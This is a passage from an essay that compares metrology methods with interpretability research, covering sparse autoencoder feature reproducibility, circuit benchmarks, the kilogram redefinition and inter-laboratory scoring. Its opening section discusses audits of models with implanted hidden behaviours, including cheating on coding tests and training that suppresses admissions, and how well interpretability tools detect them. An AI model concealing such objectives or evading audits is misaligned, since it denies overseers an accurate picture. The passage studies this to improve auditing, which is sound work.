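Five tools examined or changed the model's activations. One of them used a sparse autoencoder, for example, and another used a second language model trained to describe activations in words. Their average effect depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had made the audited model:

| How they implanted the behaviour | How they trained against admissions | Average effect of the five tools |
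|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Transcripts | Supervised | Change of less than 1 percentage point |
| Documents | KTO | Success fell by 3.5 points |
| Transcripts | KTO | Success fell by 3.8 points |

All four groups have the same 14 behaviours. A laboratory with only the first group would conclude that looking inside a model helps, and one with only the last would conclude that it hinders. The relation between results from chat and results from the internal tools cannot match that of an ordinary model in both groups, so at least one group is not commutable, and possibly none is.

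The likely reason is that some tools detect traces of the training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple interpretability techniques recovered the subject of the training documents from a model's activations. The text-continuation tool seems to benefit in a similar way. It succeeded in more than 80% of audits on models trained with documents, possibly because a model trained on reports about its own behaviour tends to write more of them. On the models that combined transcripts with KTO, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. A developer whose model picked up a bad tendency by accident would not have trained it on 40,000 documents describing that tendency, so the 58.0% is probably too optimistic for that case.

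The low scores also need careful interpretation, because the experiment measures each tool together with the agent using it. Agents given a simpler text-continuation tool did not use it in two-thirds of their audits. On one model, the sparse autoencoder pointed to the input and output format of programming problems. The hidden behaviour was writing code that passes tests by cheating, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed it. A more capable auditor might have learned more from the same evidence.

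### A genome and a language model

Some reference materials are natural objects that people have studied until they know them well. The Genome in a Bottle project, led by NIST, began with DNA from the cells of a woman in Utah. Nobody designed her genome, so the project had to determine its sequence using the same kinds of instruments that the reference would later test. A sequence is a nominal property, like a blood group.

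In a 2014 paper, Justin Zook and colleagues combined 14 data sets from five sequencing technologies to build the reference. Where the data sets disagreed, the team looked for signs of a known type of error in one of them, and left the position out if they could not decide which was right. The first version covered about three-quarters of the genome, and later versions cover more than 90%. A laboratory can buy the DNA, sequence it, and compare its results with the reference, but only in the regions covered. Its score will somewhat overstate its accuracy, because the missing regions are mostly the difficult ones.

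GPT-2 small has a similar role in interpretability. Researchers have often tested automatic search methods by checking whether they recover the IOI circuit that people worked out by hand in 2022. Unlike InterpBench's networks, GPT-2 small is a real language model, so commutability is less of a concern. But its assigned value, the published circuit, is doubtful. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the model's components one at a time on 10,000 IOI examples, some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. Replacing the block of neurons in the first layer changed the answer 99.9% of the time, yet the circuit omits this block because the original study did not examine such blocks. A search method that correctly identified the block as important could therefore score lower.

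One could try the Genome in a Bottle approach on GPT-2 small by running many search methods, certifying the heads that nearly all of them include or exclude, and leaving out the rest. This works well for DNA because sequencing technologies make different mistakes. If each of three technologies misreads one position in 1,000, and their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong at about three positions in a million. Agreement is much weaker evidence where the technologies tend to make the same mistake, such as miscounting a long run of the same letter.

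Most circuit searches rely on some form of patching, so they may well share weaknesses. They can also disagree because different ways of disabling a head define different effects, a problem that sequencing machines don't have. Since different analyses of IOI have produced circuits with very little in common, the certified part might be small. It could still be useful, because if a new method missed heads that almost every other method found, its developers would need to explain why.

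### Do methods rank alike on built and ordinary networks?

Testing InterpBench for commutability means running several search methods on a built network and on ordinary ones, then comparing the results. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) did most of this for *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They trained a network in the InterpBench style to do IOI, and ran ten methods on it and on two ordinary models, GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5. The table shows five of the ten, along with random scores.

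| Method | Built network (higher is better) | GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching, values from another sentence | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
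| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

In the first column, which covers the built network, the score is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit above a randomly chosen one from outside it, so guessing should give about 0.5. The other two columns cover ordinary models, whose true circuits are unknown, so the score there is instead the average gap, over a range of circuit sizes, between the faithfulness of the circuits found and perfect faithfulness.

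The ranks are comparable even though the scores are not. Mueller and colleagues do not report rank correlations, but one can calculate them from the published scores, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation:

| Networks compared | All ten methods | Without exact patching |
|---|---|---|
| Built network and GPT-2 small | 0.0 | 0.35 |
| Built network and Qwen-2.5 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5 | 0.47 | 0.89 |

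With all ten methods included, the ranking on Qwen-2.5 is closer to the ranking on the built network than to the one on GPT-2 small, so there is no clear sign that the built network differs most from the other two. Exact patching strongly affects this comparison because it came first on GPT-2 small, second to last on Qwen-2.5 and last on the built network. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is so slow, which may have made its results less reliable. Without it, the other nine methods rank in nearly the same order on the two ordinary models, and their order on the built network is much less similar. Information flow routes, for instance, came last on both ordinary models but tied for sixth on the built one. This method keeps a connection if the sending component's output resembles the receiving component's input, and never intervenes on the network.

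The second set of figures suggests that the built network is not fully commutable, but the evidence is weak because it covers only nine or ten methods, several of them variants of one another. The use of different scores could also explain the result, since a method may be good at finding connections that reproduce a behaviour without finding the ones the designers intended. Mueller and colleagues could separate these explanations by also calculating the faithfulness score on the built network. Scores for more methods would help too, but *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which reports a later competition on the same benchmark, gives no scores on the built network for the newly submitted methods.

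Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a "worst-case analysis", meaning that a method that can't find circuits in such small, simple networks won't find them in large ones. One reason to doubt this is that exact patching did worse than guessing on the built network but better than any other method on GPT-2 small.

### The dispute over surrogate signals

Physicists have argued about a similar problem. In 1969 Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars, which should vibrate slightly when a wave passes. Other groups built similar bars and found nothing. To show that their detectors worked, some of them fed in electrical pulses of known energy and counted how many they could recover. Their analysis recovered these pulses better than Weber's did. Weber replied that real waves might have a different shape from the pulses, and that his analysis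 might be better at detecting them.

In *Changing Order* (1985), the sociologist Harry Collins argued that calibration could not settle this dispute. Calibrating with a surrogate signal assumes that the surrogate affects the instrument in nearly the same way as the unknown signal. To check that, the physicists needed to know what gravitational waves looked like in a detector, which was what they had built the detectors to learn. Collins called the general problem the *experimenters' regress*. People judge a detector by whether it gives the right result, but they need a good detector to learn what the right result is.

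Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher of science, replied in 1994 that Weber's critics had relied on more than the pulses. They also tried Weber's preferred analysis on their own data and still found no waves. Others discovered a programming error that had produced some of his apparent detections. He had also reported simultaneous signals in his detector and another group's, but a mix-up over time zones meant he was comparing recordings made more than four hours apart. Franklin also thought the case was unusual. If a new spectrometer correctly shows the known lines of hydrogen, there is normally little reason to doubt what it shows for another gas.

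Collins is right about the logic, and his argument applies especially to hidden behaviours. A hospital can test its freeze-dried serum against fresh blood because it has plenty of patients. Auditors have few, if any, well-understood examples of a hidden objective that arose by accident in ordinary training, so they can't check whether implanted behaviours resemble natural ones. Reference models are easier to justify for testing sparse autoencoders and circuit searches, because researchers can at least run the same methods on ordinary networks and see whether they rank in the same order.

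Franklin's reply suggests that, in the meantime, researchers can use several surrogates that differ in ways that might matter, as Sheshadri and colleagues did with their four groups of models. It also suggests looking for evidence that needs no surrogate, as Chanin did with Gemma-2-2b. A tool that helped on all four groups might still fail on a hidden objective that arose by accident, but Weber's type of objection would be harder to make.

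### What a certificate would state

A certificate for a reference model would need most of the entries on a NIST certificate, and a few more. For InterpBench's own IOI network, it might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Identity | A checksum of the weights and the software version |
| Certified property | Which layers carry out each step of a simplified IOI algorithm |
| How assigned | Built in by training, then checked by replacing components one at a time |
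| Uncertainty | Components outside the circuit changed the answer on at most 0.1% of inputs |
| Conditions | Activations replaced with values from other IOI inputs |
| Intended use | Comparing circuit-search methods on small networks with one task |
| Unsuitable uses | Testing sparse autoencoders |
| Commutability | The methods and ordinary networks compared so far, with a warning about small gradients |

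Gupta and colleagues have published nearly everything in the first seven rows. The last row is the least complete, though anyone choosing a method for a large language model would need it most. For an AuditBench model, the certificate should also describe the auditor used in testing, the training method and any undesirable behaviour present before the implant.

The certificate would also need an expiry date, even though the model file never changes. Once a reference model is public, people can tune their methods to it, and results on it gradually become less informative about other networks. Ordinary models also change, so someone would have to repeat the comparison as new ones appear. A comparison with GPT-2 small provides little evidence about whether a reference model is commutable with a model released in 2026.

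## Shared feature dictionaries as common standards

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, as they do for synthetic activations. Several groups have instead published large feature dictionaries for downloadable models, and other researchers use these as a common reference. Metrologists have used two kinds of common reference. A *shared artefact* is a particular object with which everyone must compare their own standards, either directly or through a copy. A *shared definition* is a description from which any suitably equipped laboratory can make its own standard. The kilogram changed from an artefact to a definition in 2019.

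### From a cylinder to a constant

Until 20 May 2019, one kilogram was the mass of a platinum-iridium cylinder that the BIPM keeps near Paris. National institutes calibrated other weights against their own copies of this prototype. The BIPM brought out the original only a few times in a century to check the copies. According to NIST's *Kilogram*, the official copies gained about 50 micrograms on average relative to the prototype over 100 years, or 5 parts in 100 million. The copies may have picked up dirt, the prototype may have lost material, or both. Weighing them against each other could not show which had changed, and by definition the prototype's mass was always exactly 1 kg.

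*Calibration campaign against the international prototype of the kilogram* (2015) reports that, at the last check in 2014, the official copies had changed by only 1 µg in mass on average since the previous check around 1990. But the standards that the BIPM used for everyday calibrations had become lighter, and the unit it passed on differed from the prototype by 35 µg. Institutes that had recently relied on those calibrations would have shared most of this error, so they could not have found it by comparing results with one another.

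The present definition fixes the Planck constant, h, at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. A joule second is a kilogram times a square metre per second, and the metre and the second have their own definitions, so fixing this number also fixes the kilogram. BIPM's *Mise en pratique for the definition of the kilogram in the SI* (2021) describes two ways to realise it. In a *Kibble balance*, the force on a coil in a magnetic field holds up a mass m:

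mg = IBl

Here g is the acceleration of gravity, I the current, B the strength of the field and l the length of the wire. B and l are hard to measure accurately, so the operator also moves the coil through the same field at velocity v and measures the voltage, U = vBl. Combining the two equations gives m = IU/(gv), and quantum effects link the electrical measurements to h. The other method is to count the atoms in a nearly perfect sphere of silicon. The crystal is made of tiny cubes with eight atoms each, so a sphere of volume V with cubes of side a contains 8V/a³ atoms, and physicists know the mass of each atom in terms of h.

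The experiments do not yet agree well enough for each institute to rely on its own. Stock, Conceição and colleagues (2026), in *Key comparison of kilogram realizations*, recall that the eight results for h available in 2017 were statistically inconsistent. The remedy, explained in BIPM's *Guide to the Consensus Value of the kilogram* (2025), is for all institutes to use a value based on the average results of the last three comparisons. In *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented from 1 March* (2025), BIPM tells institutes to subtract 12 µg from one-kilogram masses traceable to the old prototype, and gives the new value a standard uncertainty of 20 µg.

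The new definition has therefore not removed the need for a convention. But the ten institutes in the latest comparison each used their own realisations and could see how far apart those realisations were, which was impossible when there was only one cylinder.

### Dictionaries to download

Training a full set of sparse autoencoders takes a lot of computing, so many researchers use somebody else's. These are three of the best-known releases:

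| Release | Publisher | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Google DeepMind | More than 400 autoencoders, covering every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models and some layers of the largest |
| Llama Scope (2024) | OpenMOSS, a Chinese research group | 256 autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 or 128,000 features each |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Google DeepMind | Autoencoders and related tools for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters |

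People can look up features from many such releases on Neuronpedia, a website that also hosts circuit-tracing tools that several organisations developed together. Each feature has a page showing the texts on which it is most active and a label written by a language model. The site's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced in March 2025 that the platform was open source, along with 4 terabytes of data, and has since covered additions such as Gemma Scope 2. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) lists OpenMOSS, OpenAI and Meta among the contributors and mentions a volunteer's tool for viewing two features side by side.

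Sharing a dictionary's numbers does not guarantee that its components will get the same labels. When Neuronpedia added an OpenAI model trained only on Python code, the existing labelling programs gave its components labels such as "snippets of code". Lin and colleagues wrote a new program that gave the same components labels such as "for loop and its iterable".

In one respect a downloaded dictionary is a better artefact than the cylinder, because everyone can have an exact copy and no copy drifts. It could also serve as a shared definition if another group could reproduce it from its recipe, which consists of the model, layer, training text, and the autoencoder's type and settings. Retraining with the same random seed would only make another copy. A new seed changes the autoencoder's random starting values. Since there is no reason to prefer one seed to another, a feature of the model should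 not depend on the seed.

### Matching one dictionary with another

Two dictionaries list their features in different orders, so researchers match them by direction. The *cosine similarity* of directions a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a||b|),

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5), or 0.96. Suppose that two dictionaries, A and B, have three features each, with these similarities:

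| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

A one-to-one assignment gives each feature in A a different partner in B and maximizes the total similarity. Here it pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1, and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.25. Researchers then apply a threshold, often 0.7. A1 and A2 pass but A3 does not, so the dictionaries share two-thirds of their features. If two features in A could have the same partner, A3 would match B1 and the dictionaries would share all three features.

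*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) also matches features one-to-one, but with a stricter test. An autoencoder has one direction for detecting a feature and another for writing it back into the activations. The paper counts a feature as shared only if matching on either direction gives the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B from different random seeds, shared only 30% of their features. Smaller dictionaries from Pythia 160M, a small model, shared 42%. Even with nine Pythia runs, about 35% of a dictionary's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

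These percentages depend on the training setup. The overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. Earlier research on GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and another type of autoencoder, had found more than 90% overlap. The autoencoders in each comparison saw the same text in the same order, but a second group starting from scratch would probably also choose different text, which might reduce the overlap further.

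A feature could have a convincing label and still not reappear in the other dictionary. For example, one feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, scoring 0.865 out of 1. Its closest match in the other dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.1 and responded to word fragments.

### Features that come back

A single percentage doesn't show which features a researcher can rely on. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated this for each feature by training 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations with different seeds. If X of the other 95 dictionaries contain a match for a feature, its estimated probability of reappearing is

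p = X/95.

The average was about 0.75. About 52% of features were *stable*, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% were *unstable*, reappearing in at most 5%. This result is much better than Paulo and Belrose's, but the dictionaries had only 16,384 features and the matching used only the writing directions. Letting features share a partner made little difference.

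Chance can't explain the matches, because in GPT-2's 768-dimensional activation space, the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given feature would typically have a similarity of about 0.14. Gerasimov and colleagues also repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, much like the dead-salmon test on BERT. The share of stable features collapsed, but many features still got high scores for their automatic labels, so checking for reappearance revealed a failure that the label scores would not have shown.

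Stable features also carried most of the useful signal. Unstable features are active less often, so the experimenters removed four of them for every stable one to make the comparison fairer. Removing the stable features still did much more damage to the autoencoder's reproduction of the activations and to GPT-2's next-token predictions. The labels also differed, with "substring" occurring in 39% of labels for unstable features and 11% for stable ones, and "phrase" in 4% and 32% respectively.

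This is reassuring for someone who wants to describe how a model usually works. But an auditor may care more about a rare behaviour, and a feature that matters only in a few dangerous situations would have little effect on average, whether or not it was stable.

Stability depends heavily on the type of autoencoder. TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of the most active features, while JumpReLU autoencoders, the type in Gemma Scope, learn a separate threshold for each feature. An older type, which I'll call ReLU, is trained with a penalty on total feature activity. In the table, explained variance is the share of the variation in GPT-2's activations that the dictionary reproduces.

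| Type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

A group could choose the most repeatable type, but that type would reproduce less of what the model computes. The 81% stability also does not establish that the ReLU features are closer to the model's own features.

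### Different axes in the same space

Features can fail to match even when two dictionaries have found the same part of the activation space. Suppose that dictionary A has three features along the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and dictionary B has these instead:

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3)

No feature in A has a similarity above 0.67 with any feature in B, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7. Yet each set consists of three perpendicular directions in the same three-dimensional space, so the two sets span the same subspace of the model's activations and differ only in their choice of axes.

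Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The main directions occupied by the unstable features from one seed also accounted for most of the variation among those from another. In a synthetic test, they gave 80 features independent directions and placed another 20 in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

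The evidence for GPT-2 is less exact than this picture. The subspace of the unstable features has an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768. A random direction would have about 60% of its squared length inside a subspace that large, so we should expect considerable overlap by chance. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions from one seed worked almost as well on another, which is stronger evidence. The unstable features therefore seem to occupy a recurring region, but it is far too large to have a meaning of its own. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that a different choice of axes may not explain every unstable feature.

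### Training for repeatability

Another approach is to change the training so that different seeds give more similar results. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on the squares of the autoencoder's weights. By a strict test, the share of live features common to different seeds rose from under 2% to about 35% on the language model Pythia-70M.

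Most of the dictionary's features died in the process. In one setting, only 1,699 of 16,384 remained alive. If we apply the percentages to these totals, the number of shared features rose from fewer than 330 to roughly 600, a much smaller proportional increase than from 2% to 35%. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size, but they did not test this by training an ordinary autoencoder with about 1,700 features.

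The surviving features also seemed better for *steering*, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations to change what the model writes. Steering produced text closer to the feature's label in 13.0% of trials, compared with 6.3% without the penalty. But the 13.0% excludes 115 of the 300 features sampled from the penalised dictionary, because they had no valid label. Counting them as failures would lower the rate to 8.0%.

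### Two groups with one dictionary

Suppose two groups download the same Gemma Scope dictionary and each finds a feature that is active on drug doses. Their agreement is evidence that both ran the software correctly and interpreted the texts in a similar way. It does not show that the feature belongs to the model, because they would have agreed even if no other training seed had produced it. Similarly, two laboratories with weights calibrated against the same cylinder could agree while both were wrong by 35 µg.

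Gemma Scope provides an example of this risk. Google DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that they had started every autoencoder in the collection from the same random seed. Another team had used the collection to match features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, with good results. Paulo and Belrose think those results probably depended on the shared seed. If so, an effect of the seed looked like a property of the model, and anyone who repeated the analysis with the same autoencoders would have got the same result.

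The best defence of shared dictionaries is that a standard makes results comparable even if it is set by convention. Trade and science relied on the metal kilogram for 130 years, and laboratories compare antibody levels in units based on an arbitrary batch of plasma. If a paper identifies a feature by its release, layer and number, other researchers can examine the same direction, correct its label, or test it on new text. With private dictionaries, they would first have to work out whether they were discussing the same feature.

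Some claims hold even if the feature never reappears in another dictionary. For example, if adding a certain direction to Gemma's activations makes it write about drug doses, that is true of Gemma regardless of how the direction was found. A claim that something is absent is much weaker. If an auditor searches one dictionary for a feature related to deception and finds none, a dictionary trained from another seed might still contain one, since many features that occur in only one dictionary have clear meanings.

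### Towards a definition anyone can realise

A standard based on stable features might consist of all directions that reappear in at least 95% of dictionaries trained by a stated recipe. Any group with enough computing power could realise this definition without downloading anyone else's dictionary. This would take a lot of computing, because even a feature that reappears every time needs 59 comparisons to establish a rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence. The standard would also leave out nearly half of the features in the main GPT-2 experiment. It would still depend on the recipe, as a Rockwell hardness number depends on the cone and the force used in the test.

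Gerasimov and colleagues built something close to a shared feature dictionary by pooling features from several runs, removing near-duplicates and starting a new dictionary from the features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reproduced GPT-2's activations nearly as well as an ordinary dictionary. The method resembles the way the consensus value of the kilogram is calculated, but the runs differed only in their random seeds, whereas the kilogram's value combines results from two different methods, Kibble balances and silicon spheres. A closer equivalent would pool dictionaries from different training texts and types of autoencoder.

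Subspaces could replace single directions as the unit of the standard. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) use the example of the months of the year, whose activations form a ring in the language model Mistral-7B. An ordinary autoencoder has to divide this ring among many features. They prove that if only one feature may be active at a time, the number of features needed grows at least in inverse proportion to the permitted error. Their autoencoder learns groups of directions, and one group contains the whole ring in calendar order, though the method reproduces activations less accurately overall. They also prove that, in an idealised case with a single concept, the best solution is one group that recovers the right subspace. For the groups to serve as a definition, training with different seeds would also have to produce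 the same groups, and researchers would have to agree on how to measure how closely two subspaces match.

It might also be possible to standardise effects, if different dictionaries led to the same conclusions about what happens inside a network. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, suggest this for small networks trained to solve physics equations. Only 1–2% of features matched across autoencoder seeds with a similarity above 0.7. Patil and colleagues removed the feature that best tracked a physical quantity, such as a moving wave, and measured how much of the solution changed. On average, 80% of the change fell within about a third of the domain, compared with nearly 60% for a standard statistical method. They report that this localisation was stable even though so few features matched.

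The paper's evidence for stability is weak. It compares different seeds of the physics network, not of the autoencoder, and the procedure as described runs the interventions with only one of the three autoencoders trained for each network. The paper also claims a spread below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the results it cites have standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.33 over quantities and seeds. A direct test would repeat the interventions with all three autoencoders and check whether the same parts of the solution changed.

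Even without a full standard, researchers can do better than rely on a single downloaded dictionary. A group whose argument depends on one feature could train ten more dictionaries at the same layer and report how many contain it. If all ten do, the group can say with 95% confidence that the feature reappears in at least 74% of dictionaries trained this way. If none do, the feature may still be a useful direction for steering the model, but the group should not describe it as one of the model's own concepts.

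## How laboratories compare results and what their agreement shows

When a group trains ten more dictionaries to check one feature, it uses the same code and habits each time, so a mistake in either could affect all ten. Metrologists look for such mistakes with an *inter-laboratory comparison*, or round robin, in which several laboratories measure the same or similar items under agreed conditions and compare their results.

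*The International Harmonized Protocol for the proficiency testing of analytical chemistry laboratories* (Thompson, Ellison and Wood, 2006) explains why chemists need these comparisons even if they already check their own work. A laboratory with no outside reference could have a serious bias for a long time without its own checks revealing it, even though validating a method and running regular controls should be enough in principle.

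### Testing a laboratory, a method or a national standard

A *proficiency test* assesses how well laboratories perform. An organiser sends the same material to, say, 60 food laboratories and gives each one a score. Participants normally choose their own method, but it has to be the one they use in everyday work, because their customers depend on the results of that work. The standard ISO/IEC 17043 covers the organiser's duties, and ISO 13528 covers the statistics.

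A *collaborative study* tests a method by having all the laboratories follow the same written instructions. If competent laboratories still get widely different results, the method is probably not ready for general use. ISO 5725 is the main standard for analysing such studies, and chemists can also follow the rules in Horwitz (1995), *Protocol for the Design, Conduct and Interpretation of Method-Performance Studies*.

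*Key comparisons* test national measurement standards. Under the Mutual Recognition Arrangement, which the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) drew up in 1999, national institutes accept one another's calibration certificates. Key comparisons provide the evidence that justifies this trust. BIPM's *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021) says the protocol should not require identical conditions at every institute, because the purpose is to compare the standards as each institute actually realises them.

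Interpretability groups could run either of the first two kinds of comparison. If five groups follow the same published instructions for finding a circuit and get different circuits, the instructions are suspect. If each group uses its own method, the fault may lie with a group or with its method, and the organiser can't tell which without more work.

### A round robin from start to finish

The rules for key comparisons are the most detailed. In outline, they work like this:

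1. A committee of specialists chooses the quantity to compare and appoints a *pilot institute* to run the comparison. The organisers choose the item that will travel, such as a weight or a thermometer, and may first test it with a few laboratories.
2. The pilot writes a protocol. It describes the item and how to handle it, lists the main sources of uncertainty that everyone has to evaluate, and fixes in advance how to calculate the reference value. It also states which of an institute's other services a good result would support.
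3. The item travels from one institute to the next, or each institute receives its own. This should take no more than 18 months.
4. Each institute reports its result within six weeks of finishing, with a complete uncertainty budget. The pilot leaves out any value that comes without one.
5. If a result looks anomalous, the pilot asks that institute to check for numerical errors, but does not reveal the size or direction of the anomaly. If the institute finds no error, the result stands.
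6. The pilot calculates the reference value and each institute's *degree of equivalence*, which is its deviation from that value and the expanded uncertainty of the deviation.
7. The participants and then the committee approve the report, and the results go into a public database under the institutes' names.

An institute can withdraw a result only for a reason unrelated to its own performance, such as a fault in the travelling item. Without this rule, institutes with poor results could drop out, and the published results would show much better agreement than the full set of measurements did. Institutes also publish the uncertainties they claim to achieve. If a comparison contradicts a claim and the institute has not solved the problem within six months, its regional organisation has to request the claim's suspension from the database.

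Proficiency tests are stricter in that participants can't correct even a typing error after submitting, because calculating and reporting are part of what the organiser is testing. The organiser keeps the assigned value secret until the deadline, and may send out more than one material in a round so that laboratories can't simply compare answers. However, most participants know they are taking a test, and Thompson and colleagues concede that this puts pressure on analysts to do better than usual.

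A neural network would be much easier to circulate among laboratories than a thermometer, but the uncertainty budgets would be harder to get, and a comparison without them has limited value. For example, Kirkby and Ranjram describe a set of magnetic cores that laboratories circulate to compare their measurements of energy loss. Most participants do not report their measurement error, so nobody can determine how reproducible the results are.

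### Scoring five groups

To score a result, the organiser needs something to compare it with. Thompson and colleagues list six sources for an assigned value:

- a measurement by a reference laboratory
- the certificate of a reference material
- a direct comparison with reference materials
- agreement among expert laboratories
- *formulation*, which means adding a known amount of a substance to a material that contains none
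- the consensus of the participants themselves

Testing interpretability methods on a reference model with a built-in circuit is equivalent to formulation, in which the organizer of a comparison prepares a sample of known composition. Using the participants' consensus as the reference takes less work, but it shows only which participants differ from the majority.

Thompson and colleagues recommend the *z-score*:

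z = (x − x_a)/σ_p

Here x is the laboratory's result and x_a is the assigned value. The organiser chooses σ_p, the standard deviation acceptable for the purpose of the measurement. If a laboratory performs exactly as required, about 95% of its z-scores will fall between −2 and 2. A score above 3 or below −3 calls for an investigation.

The z-score ignores the uncertainty that the laboratory stated. Comparisons of calibration laboratories therefore usually use the *E_n number*:

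E_n = (x − x_ref)/√(U_x² + U_ref²)

U_x and U_ref are the expanded uncertainties of the result and the reference value x_ref. A score between −1 and 1 is a pass. Kirkby and Ranjram use a similar score, the *zeta score*, which has standard uncertainties in place of expanded ones and is therefore twice as large when k = 2.

In an invented example, five groups measure the faithfulness of one fixed circuit in GPT-2 small, and each states an expanded uncertainty of 0.05. The organisers have a reference value of 0.84 ± 0.03 from a run over many more sentences. They have also decided that a standard deviation of 0.05 would be good enough for users of such scores.

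| Group | Faithfulness | E_n | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.81 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| C | 0.86 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.83 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| E | 0.62 | −3.8 | −4.4 |

Group E's result differs from the reference by −0.22, and the combined uncertainty is √(0.05² + 0.03²), or 0.058. Dividing the difference by the uncertainty gives a score of −3.8, which chance would almost never produce if both uncertainties were sound. Therefore, either Group E has a problem that its uncertainty budget doesn't cover, or it measured a different quantity, or the reference is wrong.

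The two scores can disagree. If Group E had reported the same result with an uncertainty of 0.25, its E_n would have been −0.9, which is a pass, but its z-score would still have been −4.4. A group can pass on E_n by stating its uncertainty honestly, even if its measurement is too crude to be useful.

Group E should first check its arithmetic. If the arithmetic is correct, it could exchange code with Group A and replace one part at a time until the results match, which laboratories with physical instruments can rarely do. They might find that Group E had set the disabled heads to zero while the other groups had replaced them with averages. In that case, 0.62 could be a good measurement of a different quantity, just as two hardness scales measure different quantities. Group E would be at fault if the protocol had specified which replacement to use; otherwise, the organisers would be at fault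 for leaving it out.

The result doesn't establish that Group E is careless or that its other findings are wrong. Groups A to D passed, which shows that they can measure one score on one circuit, but the comparison didn't test whether that circuit is how the model solves the task.

Without a reference value, the organisers could still compare the groups with each other. BIPM allows this in exceptional cases, when a committee decides that a reference value would not be appropriate for technical reasons. Groups A to D all agree with one another within their uncertainties, and Group E disagrees with all four. That would be a good reason to investigate Group E first, but the agreement among the other four does not prove that 0.84 is correct.

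### Scatter within and between groups

A collaborative study uses the same kind of data to judge a method. Under ISO 5725, each laboratory repeats the measurement several times, and the organiser splits the total variance into two parts:

s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

The *repeatability variance*, s_r², is the average variance among repeated results within a laboratory. The *between-laboratory variance*, s_L², comes from differences in the laboratories' biases. Their sum is the *reproducibility variance*, s_R². To find s_L², the organiser takes the variance of the laboratories' averages and subtracts s_r²/n, where n is the number of repeats, because the averages would differ slightly even if no laboratory had a bias.

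Suppose that each result in the invented example is the average of four runs with different random seeds, and that the standard deviation between such runs is 0.02. The variance of the five averages is 0.0096. Subtracting the part due to seeds, 0.02²/4 or 0.0001, and taking the square root gives a between-group standard deviation of about 0.097. Combining this with the standard deviation between runs gives a reproducibility standard deviation of 0.099, about five times what any group would see by changing its own seeds.

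Group E accounts for most of this. Without it, the between-group standard deviation would be 0.018 and the reproducibility standard deviation 0.027. If Group E had departed from the instructions, the organiser of a collaborative study could reasonably leave it out, since its result would be weak evidence about the method. If it had followed them, leaving it out would hide a weakness in the method. Five groups are also too few for a reliable estimate when one of them can change it this much.

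### Sixteen values of Newton's constant

Newton's constant, G, sets the strength of gravity. Two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r attract each other with the force Gm₁m₂/r². Physicists agree on this definition, so those who report different values of G are still measuring the same quantity, whereas two groups with different faithfulness scores may be measuring different things.

They do disagree. CODATA, the international committee that recommends values for physical constants, uses 16 measurements of G. The table gives five of them from *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2024), in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻²:

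| Institution and year of publication | G | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| BIPM, 2001 | 6.67559 | 0.00027 |
| Huazhong University of Science and Technology, 2010 | 6.67349 | 0.00018 |
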